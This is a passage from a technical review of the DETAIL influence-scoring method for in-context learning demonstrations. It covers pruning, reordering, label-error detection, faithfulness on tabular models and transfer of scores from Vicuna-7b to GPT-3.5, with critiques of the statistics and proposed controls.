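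The comparison doesn't include accuracy for the unpruned prompt, but it can be estimated roughly from the reordering experiments, which measured accuracy for full prompts with three and with six wrong labels. Interpolating to five wrong labels, a quarter of the total, gives about 0.61 on Subj, 0.53 on SST-2 and 0.45 on Rotten Tomatoes. By this estimate, removing half the demonstrations according to their scores raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Pruning didn't always restore the accuracy of a prompt with no wrong labels. With 20 correct demonstrations in random order, Vicuna-7b reached 0.665 on SST-2 and 0.660 on Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 0.607 and 0.555 after pruning.

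### Why order matters

Most language models are causal, meaning they process text from left to right, so a demonstration's vectors depend on the demonstrations before it. In prefix language models, all the demonstrations can influence one another. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found that causal models are more sensitive to reordering than prefix models, as would be expected from this difference.

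Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that changing only the order of the examples in a prompt could move accuracy from nearly state-of-the-art to random guessing. An order that worked well for one model didn't necessarily work for another.

The effect is smaller in newer models but hasn't disappeared. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and the closed model GPT-5 nano in *Order Matters*. For each data set, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and put each set into ten orders. Reordering the same demonstrations produced an average standard deviation in accuracy of 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 points for using different demonstrations in a fixed order. Larger models were generally more stable, but GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order than to the choice of demonstrations.

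*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that as the number of demonstrations grows, the variation between orders shrinks on classification tasks but increases on reasoning tasks whose demonstrations include worked solutions. The study used Qwen models with 14 billion parameters and five random orders. Reordering can therefore probably improve classification most in short prompts like those in *DETAIL*.

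The position of the whole block of demonstrations also matters. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) tested ten open models with the block in different positions relative to the instructions and the user's message. Putting it at the start gave the most accurate and stable answers, with gains of up to 6 points. An influence score can't measure this effect because it only compares demonstrations within the block.

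### Reordering by self-influence

*DETAIL* tested where a bad demonstration does the most harm by giving one of the 20 demonstrations a wrong label and moving it through the prompt. Vicuna-7b was more accurate when the mislabelled demonstration was near the front or the back than in the middle.

This is surprising because *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that language models make best use of information at the beginning or end of a long input, which suggests that a wrong label should do the most harm there. Nguyen and Wong also found the largest influences at the last position, in prompts with four examples. *Lost in the Middle* had models find one relevant document or value among many, whereas no single demonstration in a classification prompt contains the answer. That difference might explain why the ends matter less for classification, but not why the middle should matter more. The pattern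 may be specific to Vicuna-7b and these data sets.

The researchers used it to reorder prompts by self-influence. For Subj and Rotten Tomatoes, they put the two demonstrations with the highest self-influence first and the rest in ascending order, so other suspicious demonstrations ended up just before the query. For SST-2, they put the demonstrations in descending order. The table shows Vicuna-7b's accuracy with a random order and after reordering.

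| Wrong labels | Subj | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.722 → 0.743 | 0.665 → 0.679 | 0.660 → 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.655 → 0.685 | 0.607 → 0.630 | 0.553 → 0.582 |
| 6 | 0.588 → 0.604 | 0.487 → 0.520 | 0.398 → 0.425 |

With zero or three wrong labels, the gains are 1.4 to 3.0 points, and with six they are 1.6 to 3.2. Every gain is more than twice its standard error. But the researchers chose a different rule for SST-2 after looking at the accuracy curves, and the paper doesn't mention using separate data for that choice, so part of the gain may come from fitting the rules to these data sets. AG News is missing from the reordering results, so it's also unclear which rule a user should apply to a new task.

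One alternative is to try several random orders and keep the best. Li and colleagues found that 16 to 32 orders were enough to get over 98% of the accuracy of the best order they found on classification tasks, and that about 250 labelled queries were enough to choose between them. Testing 16 orders on 250 queries takes 4,000 calls, whereas self-influence takes one run. But the search works on a black-box model and requires no theory about where bad demonstrations belong, so it is the safer choice for a prompt that someone will use many times. In Li and colleagues' tests on two sets of maths problems, the best order for one did no better than a random order on the other, so the search has to be repeated for each new task.

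### Changing the representations and the model

The good results with other late layers and with the vector at the label suggest that *DETAIL*'s scores don't depend on a lucky choice of layer or token. In a more informative test, *DETAIL* replaced the language model's hidden states with vectors from a separate sentence encoder. With the encoder, accuracy after pruning was 0.665 on Subj, 0.475 on SST-2, 0.510 on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.408 on AG News. With the model's own hidden states, it was higher by 8.2, 13.2, 4.5 and 0.4 points, respectively. On three of the four data sets, the hidden states therefore seem to contain useful information that a general-purpose encoder misses. This is some of the paper's better evidence that the scores reflect the model and not just the text.

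Averaging the two kinds of vectors gave 0.758, 0.579, 0.575 and 0.425 on the four data sets. The mean is 0.584, compared with 0.580 for hidden states alone. This difference is well within the noise, although *DETAIL* describes the combination as state of the art.

The method was less reliable on Mamba-2.8b, a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. Removing demonstrations with high query influence still lowered accuracy more than removing low-influence ones. But self-influence was close to chance at finding wrong labels on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. Pruning worked on the two-class data sets but did poorly on AG News.

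*DETAIL* suggests that Mamba-2.8b may be too small to form a good internal optimizer, and notes that the method wasn't designed for state-space models. The experiment changes both size and architecture, so it can't show which one is responsible. Testing a transformer with about 3 billion parameters would have helped separate the two. The removal test that Mamba passed is also the one in which the scores use the correct answer to the same query used to measure accuracy.

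### What the designs have in common

All the language-model tests in *DETAIL* use classification prompts with 20 short demonstrations and letters in place of natural labels. The gains may be smaller with natural labels, since a model can then more easily ignore a wrong label.

Many of the results also depend on errors that the researchers added. In *DETAIL*, every pruning test on unseen queries used prompts with wrong labels in a quarter of the demonstrations. Reordering is the only practical use with results on prompts without added errors, and its gains there were 1.4 to 2.4 points. Shortening a carefully checked prompt would require scores that distinguish useful demonstrations from redundant ones, and these experiments hardly test this.

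## Whether the scores match the effect of actually removing an example

Removing the lowest-scored demonstrations can improve a prompt even if the scores are poor estimates of what each demonstration does. Faithfulness is a stricter requirement because the scores must agree with measured leave-one-out effects. Researchers usually report this agreement as a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

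Suppose 20% of the demonstrations in a long prompt have wrong labels, and deleting those helps most. Suppose also that a score ranks all of them at the bottom but orders the correct demonstrations at random. Removing the lowest-scored fifth then leaves the same prompt as removing the fifth with the worst measured effects. But the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects is only about 0.48 over the whole prompt. Among the correct demonstrations it is zero, so the score can't help choose which of those to remove.

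In the label-detection test in *DETAIL*, self-influence found wrong labels well but leave-one-out barely beat chance on the same prompts, so the two must have ranked the demonstrations quite differently. Both rankings could be correct, because they concern different losses. Good detection is therefore no evidence that the scores predict the effect of deleting a demonstration. The damage tests come closer to checking this, although they change up to ten demonstrations at once and measure only accuracy. None of these experiments correlated the scores with the measured effects of single deletions.

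### The test on tabular models

Benihaddadene and colleagues ran that comparison on 38 classification data sets from TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data. They used two tabular models, TabDPT and TabICLv2, with contexts of up to 4,096 rows. As the reference, they deleted each row in turn and reran the model. They also flipped 20% of the labels and measured how well each method ranked the wrong ones first. The table gives this as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one, so random ranking would score 0.5.

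| Method | TabDPT, faithfulness | TabDPT, AUC | TabICLv2, faithfulness | TabICLv2, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | – | 0.90 | – | 0.80 |
| DemoShapley | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.60 | – | – |
| *DETAIL* | −0.06 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.37 |
| TICDA | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

*DETAIL* failed on both measures. Its AUC was 0.37, so someone checking rows in the order of its scores would find the errors later than someone checking at random.

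TICDA did well on both models. DemoShapley was more faithful than TICDA on TabDPT and about equally faithful on TabICLv2, where the gap of 0.02 is much smaller than the variation between data sets. The researchers ran DemoShapley with only eight random orders per context. TICDA's clearer advantage is speed, since it took under three seconds, while DemoShapley and leave-one-out took at least hundreds of times as long.

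The 0.67 on TabICLv2 is for self-influence. Query influence, the score for pruning, reached only 0.33. Self-influence is never negative, but deleting a row can help or harm other queries, so the 0.67 probably describes how deleting a row affects that row's own loss. For pruning a context for new queries, 0.33 is the more relevant number.

Part of any such correlation comes from the flipped labels. Two rankings that both tend to put wrong labels at the same end will correlate even if they agree on nothing else. If a fraction $p$ of the labels is wrong and the two rankings have AUCs of $A_1$ and $A_2$, this part is about

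$$12\,p(1-p)\left(A_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(A_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

If both rankings detect the wrong labels perfectly and $p = 0.2$, the formula gives the 0.48 from the opening example. For TICDA's average AUCs in the table, it gives about 0.29 on TabDPT and 0.22 on TabICLv2. The measured values for TICDA's self-influence scores are well above these, so the scores must contain information beyond which labels are wrong. Query influence had an AUC of 0.86, and the formula then gives 0.21, not far below the measured 0.33. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it assumes that the same leave-one-out ranking underlies both measures. If it's roughly right, query influence on TabICLv2 contains little information about which of the correctly labelled rows matter.

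The pruning results fit this reading. With 40% of the labels flipped, pruning with TICDA raised balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) until 40 to 45% of the rows were gone, about the share of wrong labels. With 20% flipped, pruning eventually lowered accuracy below that of the full context. Rescoring after every 5% of removals prevented this.

DemoShapley shows the opposite mismatch. It was the most faithful method on TabDPT, but pruning with it worked about as well as removing rows at random. Faithfulness concerns the effect of deleting a single row from the full context, while pruning removes hundreds or thousands of rows together, so a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good pruned context either.

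### Why *DETAIL* failed on these models

Benihaddadene and colleagues blame the ridge penalty, which *DETAIL* counts in full as part of each demonstration's loss. For self-influence, they show that this changes the score from $T_i$ to

$$T_i + X_i + C.$$

The constant $C$ is the same for every demonstration, so it can't affect the ranking. The term $X_i$ can change the ranking because it varies between demonstrations. It is positive if giving demonstration $i$ more weight would shrink the regression's coefficients, and negative if doing so would enlarge them.

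The experiment is close to a controlled test of this explanation. Both methods fit the same regression with a penalty of 10. If they also used the same representations, their formulas differ only in the added penalty term. The unusual model type, the thousands of rows and any flaw in the representations would then affect TICDA too, so none of them could explain the gap without the penalty term.

Still, the penalty term doesn't necessarily impair detection. In the earlier example with three comedies and a documentary, the formula in *DETAIL* ranks the mislabelled review first, with a self-influence of 0.69, compared with 0.19 for the correct comedies and 0.02 for the documentary. With fewer demonstrations than dimensions and a penalty near zero, the same formula reverses the ranking. Small examples can't show which case applies to a real table, but the formulas allow a partial reversal with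 thousands of rows if a penalty of 10 exceeds the eigenvalues of most directions in the data. That would produce an AUC somewhat below 0.5. This is an inference, and the paper doesn't report the eigenvalues that would confirm it.

The re-run also used different settings from the original. Its penalty of 10 is ten times the one *DETAIL* used for query influence in language models and ten billion times the one it used for finding wrong labels, and the unwanted term grows with the penalty. Benihaddadene and colleagues tested how sensitive their own method is to the penalty, but judging *DETAIL* fairly would require the same test for its scores. An implementation error, such as sorting the scores in the wrong direction, would also give an AUC below chance, though the paper contains no evidence of one.

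### What carries over to language models

The failure on tables doesn't overturn the results on Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-13b, where *DETAIL* did find wrong labels. The settings differ in almost every respect that matters to the regression:

| | *DETAIL* on language models | Re-run on tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20 | up to 4,096 |
| Dimensions | 1,000 after projection | 512 for TabICLv2 |
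| Penalty | 1.0 or $10^{-9}$ | 10 |
| Labels that the representation can reflect | earlier demonstrations only | the whole context |

TICDA's success doesn't automatically carry over either. The exact deletion formula would correct for the high leverages in a short prompt, but we can't tell from tables whether the surrogate approximates a language model well.

A small experiment would settle this. For a prompt with 20 demonstrations, measuring every leave-one-out effect on one query takes 21 runs. At the speed implied by the timings in *DETAIL*, 100 prompts would take about nine minutes on one GPU. The same runs could be used to compare both formulas at several penalties.

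The closest evidence on language models concerns passages of text instead of demonstrations. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares four attribution methods on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. One of its measures, LDS, is how well the scores predict the relative effects of removing different sets of passages. Over five data sets, ContextCite scored between 0.77 and 0.97, while TokenShapley, which computes its scores from hidden states, scored between 0.11 and 0.58. Trinh and colleagues point out that LDS suits ContextCite by design, because ContextCite removes passages at random many times and fits a sparse linear model to the results.

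TokenShapley compares hidden states by nearest neighbours and uses no regression or influence function, so its low scores are not clear evidence about *DETAIL*. The results do show that hidden states can predict the effect of removing text poorly, and that scores fitted to real removals can be very faithful on current open models.

### How far the representations move

Both influence methods estimate the effect of deleting a row while holding the other rows' representations fixed. To test this simplification, Benihaddadene and colleagues deleted single rows from contexts of different sizes, reran TabICLv2, and measured how far the other rows' vectors moved. They used four large data sets and deleted the same 16 rows, half of them mislabelled, one at a time from every context. The table gives the median shift as a percentage of a vector's length.

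| Rows in the context | Remaining rows | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| 1,024 | 1.73 | 1.71 |
| 2,048 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 8,192 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The shift roughly halves whenever the context doubles, and the paper correctly concludes that the error on each representation becomes small in large contexts. This doesn't quite show that the scores become more accurate, because the effect of deleting one row also roughly halves when the context doubles. If both shrink at the same rate, the shift can distort the estimated effect just as much with 8,192 rows as with 512. To check this, we would need to compare the change in loss that the shift causes with the change from refitting the regression, but the paper reports only the size of the shift.

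Deleting a mislabelled row also moved the other vectors 1.6 to 1.8 times as far as deleting a correct one. The simplification is therefore least accurate for mislabelled rows, which are the ones a user most wants to find.

The faithfulness results are better evidence that the simplification is tolerable on tables, because the reference runs include all the movement the scores leave out. Self-influence still reached correlations of 0.67 and 0.79 despite this error and all the others.

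A shift of 0.5% at 4,096 rows is no reason to expect a small shift for a prompt with 20 demonstrations. If the shift kept growing in proportion to $1/n$ below 512 rows, it would reach about 74% at 20. It grew more slowly than that between 1,024 and 512 rows, and extending the slower rate gives about a third. Neither figure is a forecast, because both extrapolate far beyond the measurements and apply to a different kind of model.

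The vectors may move less in a language model, because the vector for a film review depends heavily on the review's own words, and deleting a demonstration can't affect the vectors of earlier demonstrations. But when a prompt uses the letters A and B as labels, only the earlier demonstrations show what the letters mean, so a deletion may change the later vectors considerably. Neither *DETAIL* nor Benihaddadene and colleagues measured this shift on a language model. The 21 runs per prompt that would test faithfulness would also produce the vectors needed to measure it.

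### Prompts in which one example settles the rule

Leave-one-out is an imperfect reference, as Ye and colleagues' tasks show. In one task, each sentence contains "like" or "love" and either a city or an animal. Most examples pair "like" with a city and have the label True, or pair "love" with an animal and have the label False, so the label could depend on the verb or on the object. A single example that pairs "like" with an animal and has the label True shows that the label depends on the verb.

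The researchers hid each example from the model's attention in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell relative to the probability of the wrong rule's answer. Hiding the decisive example should cause the largest drop. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, along with the model's accuracy on questions that follow the rule it prefers when the decisive example is missing.

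| Task | Accuracy under the preferred rule (%) | Decisive example ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply the number of letters | 65.5 | 92.2 |
| Letter by position or by being different | 98.0 | 56.0 |
| Verb or object | 100.0 | 50.3 |
| Tense or article | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5 | 51.1 |

Each rule was correct for half of the questions. On three tasks, the model almost always defaulted to the same rule, and hiding examples identified the decisive one only about half the time, presumably when the default rule gave the wrong answer. The last task fits this explanation less well, because the model's preference for one rule was much weaker there, but hiding examples worked just as poorly.

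Even a score that matched the leave-one-out effect exactly would miss the example, so these misses aren't errors in measuring that effect. Finding the example that settles the rule is a different task from finding the one whose removal changes the answer.

Ye and colleagues didn't test influence functions, but a small regression suggests how they might behave. Each sentence is represented by two numbers. The first is +1 for "like" or −1 for "love", and the second is +1 for a city or −1 for an animal. The labels are +1 for True and −1 for False. The regression is fitted to nine ambiguous examples and one decisive one, with a penalty of 1, which gives weights of 0.81 for the verb and 0.14 for the object. For a query that pairs "love" with a city, whose correct label is False, the decisive example has an influence of 0.07 and every other example has an influence of exactly zero.

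The surrogate therefore singles out the decisive example even when the language model would have followed the verb without it. In that case the score correctly identifies which example determines the rule but misrepresents that example's effect on the model. The surrogate's result depends on both features being represented equally strongly. Real hidden states might represent the verb much more strongly than the object, and then the regression would also favor the verb.

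Gradient-based scores tended to get worse in larger models, while asking the model to name the most helpful example worked better, especially on simple recall. As prompts for Gemma-2-2B grew from 10 to 100 examples, gradient-based scores stayed about as accurate or improved, but the model's own choices became less accurate. No method worked well on the last three tasks in the table.

Attribution was even harder when the model wrote out its reasoning. When the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B worked through the add-or-multiply task step by step, hiding examples ranked the decisive one first in 11.3% of cases, about the 10% expected by chance. The reasoning text received about 82% of the total score. The experiment hid examples only while the model produced its final answer, after the reasoning already contained what the model had taken from them. A better test would make the model write its reasoning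 again after each deletion, which takes many more tokens.

### Answers the model already knows

A demonstration can also have no measurable effect because the model learned the same information in training. Trinh and colleagues created this situation by fine-tuning models on cybersecurity texts, which raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions answered without context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. They gave the models six passages per question, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts the models had not trained on, and compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning.

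The rankings changed a lot. Their agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places count most. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.32 on average. The study plausibly attributes the change to the new knowledge, but fine-tuning also changes a model in other ways, and some of the methods involve random sampling. Fine-tuning on unrelated texts, and repeating the scoring on an unchanged model, would show how much of the change has other causes.

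The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell whether a passage contributed through the context or duplicated what the model had already learned. At best they were right 52% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. That is the right standard for checking an answer against its sources, but if the goal is to shorten the prompt, a passage the model no longer needs should get a low score.

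Demonstrations with natural labels raise the same issue. The surrogate regression learns the labels only from the demonstrations, so it can give high scores to film reviews whose removal would not affect a model that already knows the word "positive". In the fine-tuning experiment, scores from the three methods based on output probabilities shifted lower, while those from TokenShapley, which uses hidden states, hardly changed. Scores from a regression on hidden states may also be slow to reflect what a model already knows. Anyone using them to shorten a prompt with natural labels should delete a few high-scored and low-scored demonstrations and check whether the model's loss changes as predicted.

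## The transfer test on GPT-3.5

*DETAIL* contains one experiment on whether scores from an open model are useful for prompting a closed one. The researchers computed influence scores on Vicuna-7b, used them to prune or reorder prompts, and ran the new prompts on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. They estimate that the API calls cost about 500 dollars. The conference slides present the result in general terms, as evidence that scores from white-box models transfer to black-box models.

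### Pruning

The pruning test compared removing demonstrations by score with removing them at random. The researchers removed ten demonstrations from each prompt, presumably out of 20 as in their tests on open models, and measured GPT-3.5's accuracy on 20 test queries. They ran 20 trials per data set. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard error in brackets.

| Data set | Pruned by score | Pruned at random | Difference |
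|---|---|---|---|
| Subj | 0.842 (0.022) | 0.660 (0.035) | +0.182 |
| SST-2 | 0.812 (0.020) | 0.618 (0.055) | +0.194 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.690 (0.047) | 0.420 (0.051) | +0.270 |
| AG News | 0.515 (0.031) | 0.447 (0.027) | +0.068 |

The mean gain is 17.9 percentage points. If the errors in the two columns are independent, the gains on the two-class data sets are 3.3 to 4.5 times their standard errors. The gain on AG News is only 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

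Pruning by one model's scores therefore produced better prompts for another model than random pruning did. *DETAIL* doesn't report GPT-3.5's accuracy on the unpruned prompts, so we can't tell whether pruning by score raised accuracy or just lowered it less than random pruning did.

The test was also small. Its 3,200 calls would cost about a dollar, assuming 500 tokens per pruned prompt and the quoted price of 50 cents per million input tokens. Using 120 queries, as in the open-model tests, would have cost about five dollars. If every trial used the same 20 queries, the standard errors leave out the variation from sampling the queries.

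### Did the pruned prompts contain wrong labels?

In the pruning tests on open models, the researchers gave five of the 20 demonstrations wrong labels. *DETAIL* doesn't state whether they did the same for GPT-3.5, and the answer greatly affects what the result means.

In the reordering test, GPT-3.5's accuracy on full prompts with correct labels in random order was 0.708 on Subj, 0.799 on SST-2 and 0.901 on Rotten Tomatoes. If the pruning prompts also had correct labels, randomly removing half the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 18 points on SST-2 and 48 points on Rotten Tomatoes. Drops that large are hard to believe when the model only has to learn which of two letters stands for which class.

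The results fit better if the pruning prompts contained wrong labels. With three wrong labels, accuracy on the full prompts was 0.628, 0.720 and 0.788. Extending the decline in a straight line to five wrong labels gives roughly 0.57, 0.67 and 0.71. Accuracy after random pruning was 0.660, 0.618 and 0.420. The first two pairs are close enough, given that the two tests probably used different queries. The pruning prompts therefore probably did contain wrong labels, but this is an inference.

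Rotten Tomatoes doesn't fit either way. An accuracy of 0.420 is below chance for a two-class task. The shortfall is only 1.6 standard errors, so it might be bad luck, but the accuracy is also 29 points below the extrapolated figure. As with the open model on the same data set, many answers may have been something other than the two letters, and part of the 27-point gain may then reflect better-formatted answers. Counting the answers that weren't one of the two letters would settle this. Without Rotten Tomatoes, the mean gain is 14.8 points.

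### Reordering

For the second task, the researchers reordered the examples in each prompt by self-influence, again computed on Vicuna-7b, and ran 80 trials on each of three data sets. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy with the examples in random order and after reordering. The changes in brackets are as reported in *DETAIL*.

| Wrong labels | Subj | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.708 → 0.711 (+0.002) | 0.799 → 0.792 (−0.007) | 0.901 → 0.909 (+0.008) |
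| 3 | 0.628 → 0.660 (+0.032) | 0.720 → 0.742 (+0.022) | 0.788 → 0.816 (+0.028) |

Reordering made almost no difference when the labels were correct and added 2 to 3 points when three of them were wrong.

The standard errors for these figures look too small. They are about a tenth of those for the same test on Vicuna-7b, which also had 80 trials. If they are right, accuracy with correct labels typically varied by only 0.5 to 0.7 points between random trials, compared with 12 to 25 points between randomly pruned prompts in the pruning test. Each trial may have averaged the results of many prompts, or the researchers may have divided the standard deviation by the number of trials instead of its square root, which would make the errors about nine times too small.

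If the printed standard errors are right, reordering prompts with correct labels slightly but clearly lowered accuracy on SST-2 and raised it on Rotten Tomatoes. If the errors should be nine times larger, none of the three changes with correct labels is distinguishable from zero. The gains with wrong labels would still be 2.8 to 4.2 times their standard errors, so the main pattern holds in both cases.

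### Is GPT-3.5 just less sensitive to order?

*DETAIL* attributes the lack of improvement with correct labels to GPT-3.5's "stronger inference power", which supposedly makes the order of the demonstrations matter less. It cites Lu and colleagues, whose results support this only in part. They tested the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on prompts with four demonstrations. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on another set of film reviews, but 7.3 on Subj. They concluded that a larger model doesn't guarantee low variance.

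If GPT-3.5 resembles GPT-3 in this respect, better orders existed for Subj, but reordering by self-influence didn't produce them. Newer closed models aren't necessarily less sensitive to order. In tests by Li and colleagues, reordering changed GPT-5 nano's accuracy by 2.3 points on average, about twice the change for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

A rival explanation is that good orders don't carry over between models. Lu and colleagues ranked all 24 orders of the same four demonstrations by accuracy, and the rankings for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. One order that gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 gave 51.6% on the next smaller one. The reordering rules in *DETAIL* come from measuring where a wrong label harms Vicuna-7b least. *DETAIL* doesn't report the same measurements for GPT-3.5, whose best positions may differ.

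The results with wrong labels also fit poorly with the explanation in *DETAIL*. If GPT-3.5 were simply less sensitive to order, it should benefit less from reordering whether or not some labels are wrong. But with three wrong labels, its gains were within 0.2 points of Vicuna's on all three data sets. It seems more likely that the scores helped GPT-3.5 mainly by identifying the wrong labels, and so helped little when there were none.

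### How much wrong labels could explain

A wrong label harms any model that learns from the prompt. If B stands for opinions and one opinion is labelled A, that demonstration pushes the model towards the wrong letter. A method that finds the error using Vicuna-7b's hidden states will therefore improve the prompt for GPT-3.5 too, even if the two models use correct demonstrations in completely different ways.

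This could account for much of the pruning result. If five of 20 labels are wrong, random pruning leaves an average of 2.5 wrong labels among the remaining ten demonstrations, and in about 15% of cases it leaves four or five. Scores that ranked the wrong labels lowest would leave ten correct demonstrations every time. The results on SST-2 fit this explanation. Judging by the standard errors, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 25 points between randomly pruned prompts and only 9 points between prompts pruned by score, so the scores may have helped largely by preventing very bad prompts. On Rotten Tomatoes, though, the spread was more than 20 points with both methods.

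The size of the gains also suggests that the scores mainly pick out wrong labels. Pruning by score beat random pruning by 17.9 points on GPT-3.5, about twice the average gain on Vicuna. If the scores mainly captured Vicuna's own way of using a prompt, they should have helped Vicuna most. Removing wrong labels can help GPT-3.5 more, because a model that learns the letters better has more accuracy to lose from wrong ones. In the reordering test, three wrong labels did lower GPT-3.5's accuracy slightly more than Vicuna's on every data set. The comparison of gains is rough because the pruning tests on the two models used different numbers of queries.

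The scores may still contain other useful information about GPT-3.5, but the experiment can't detect it because random choice was the only baseline. Query influence also had an advantage over random choice if it used the correct labels of 20 validation queries, as it did in the open-model tests. Any of the rival methods tested on an open model could have served as a second baseline. Sentence-embedding similarity would have been especially useful because it ignores the language model.

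The experiment also covers only one source model and one target model, and this pair may favour transfer. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so Vicuna may resemble GPT-3.5 more than most open models of its size do.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Researchers can no longer count on repeating the experiment on the same model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, and the company's standard API doesn't accept requests for models that have been shut down. But the missing controls would work on any current closed model, and most are cheap. The costs below use the GPT-3.5 price to show what the original researchers could have afforded.

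The simplest control is to prune prompts in which every label is correct. If pruning by score still beats random pruning, the scores contain information beyond which labels are wrong. The difference would probably be small, since the reordering gains disappeared when every label was correct, so the test would need more data. With 80 trials of 120 queries each, the standard error of the difference should be around one point, and the test would cost about five dollars per data set.

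Another control uses the experimenters' record of which labels they changed. Removing the five wrong demonstrations and five randomly chosen correct ones shows how well perfect error detection would work on its own. If pruning by score does no better, there is no need to assume that the scores contain any information about how either model uses correct demonstrations.

In practice nobody has such a record, so it is also worth testing a label-error detector that doesn't depend on how a language model processes the prompt. It could use vectors from a sentence encoder to find similar texts and compare their labels. *DETAIL* computed influence scores from such vectors in its open-model tests, where they did worse than scores from hidden states on all four data sets, but it doesn't report using them to prune prompts for GPT-3.5. If hidden states also did better in that test, the reason might be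 that they are better at exposing wrong labels, so one would also have to count how many wrong labels each method removed. With only 20 short reviews, a person could also check the labels by hand.

The most direct control is to measure deletion effects on the target model and correlate them with the scores from the source model. Benihaddadene and colleagues compared scores with exhaustive deletions on the same tabular model, and the same can be done across models. With 20 demonstrations and 20 labelled queries, the comparison takes 420 calls per prompt. At 1,000 tokens per call, this costs about 21 cents per prompt, or 17 dollars for the 80 prompts in the pruning test. The API would have to return label probabilities. The correlation should be calculated separately for the correctly labelled demonstrations, since wrong labels alone can produce a sizeable correlation.

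If that correlation is low, the cause could be either a poor surrogate regression or a real difference between the models. Measuring the effects of the same deletions on Vicuna-7b would distinguish the two. If Vicuna's measured effects predict those on the closed model but its influence scores don't, a better surrogate could fix the problem. If the measured effects don't predict them either, even a score that matched Vicuna's measured effects exactly would predict the closed model's poorly.

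## Other evidence on transfer between models

Besides *DETAIL*, several other studies chose examples with one model and used them on another, though few used influence functions. The studies transferred different kinds of information, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Some selections helped every model that researchers tried, while an example order that worked well for one model could be useless for another.

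### What a score contains

A score can reflect a defect in the demonstration, such as a wrong label. It can also reflect relevance to the query, since a comedy review usually helps more with another comedy review than a documentary review does. The rest of the score depends on the particular model, which may, for example, give extra weight to the last demonstration or tend to answer "positive" whatever the review says.

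The GPT-3.5 results suggested that information about defects should transfer well. Information about relevance should mostly transfer between models trained on similar language, because relevance is a relation between two texts. A model's reactions depend on how it was trained, so there is no general reason to expect the same reactions from another model.

The mix matters. Suppose the three parts vary independently, each has the same variance $V$ in both models, and the models' reactions are unrelated. The correlation between their scores is then

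$$\rho = \frac{V_{\text{defect}} + V_{\text{relevance}}}{V_{\text{defect}} + V_{\text{relevance}} + V_{\text{reaction}}}.$$

With invented variances of 6 for defects, 2 for relevance and 4 for reactions, the correlation is 8/12, or 0.67. Correcting all the labels lowers it to 2/6, or 0.33. A transfer test on prompts full of wrong labels can therefore look much better than the same test on clean prompts.

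### Influence scores without added errors

The original tests of InfICL used natural labels with no deliberate errors. In *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis*, M.S., Van and Wu (2024) used Llama-2-7B to embed every example in a large pool and trained a three-layer classifier on the embeddings. They scored each example by its influence on the classifier's loss over a validation set, then selected equal numbers of top-scoring examples from each class.

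They gave the chosen examples to OPT-6.7B and to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All four are open, but the method only sends them prompts, as it would with a closed model. The data sets were CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), RTE (whether one text implies another) and SST-2. The table gives the gain in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over prompts of 8, 16 and 32 examples. The similarity baseline picks the examples whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

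| Target | Gain over random choice | Gain over similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (also the source) | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| OPT-6.7B without SST-2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The gains on the two larger Llama models are about as big as on the source model, so the selection seems to lose little in transfer within this family. The researchers ran 24 significance tests, one for each combination of target, data set and baseline, and InfICL was significantly better in 20 of them at the 5% level. Three of the four exceptions involved OPT-6.7B, the only target from a different family.

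OPT's large average gain comes from SST-2, where accuracy rose from about 60% with random examples to more than 90%. The reported accuracy and F1 score imply that, with eight random examples, OPT answered "positive" for nearly nine reviews in ten, although only about half were positive. Llama-2-7B didn't have this bias, so examples chosen with one model corrected another model's bias. Using equal numbers of examples from each class may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the similarity baseline also balanced the classes and OPT leaned heavily towards "negative" with eight of that baseline's examples.

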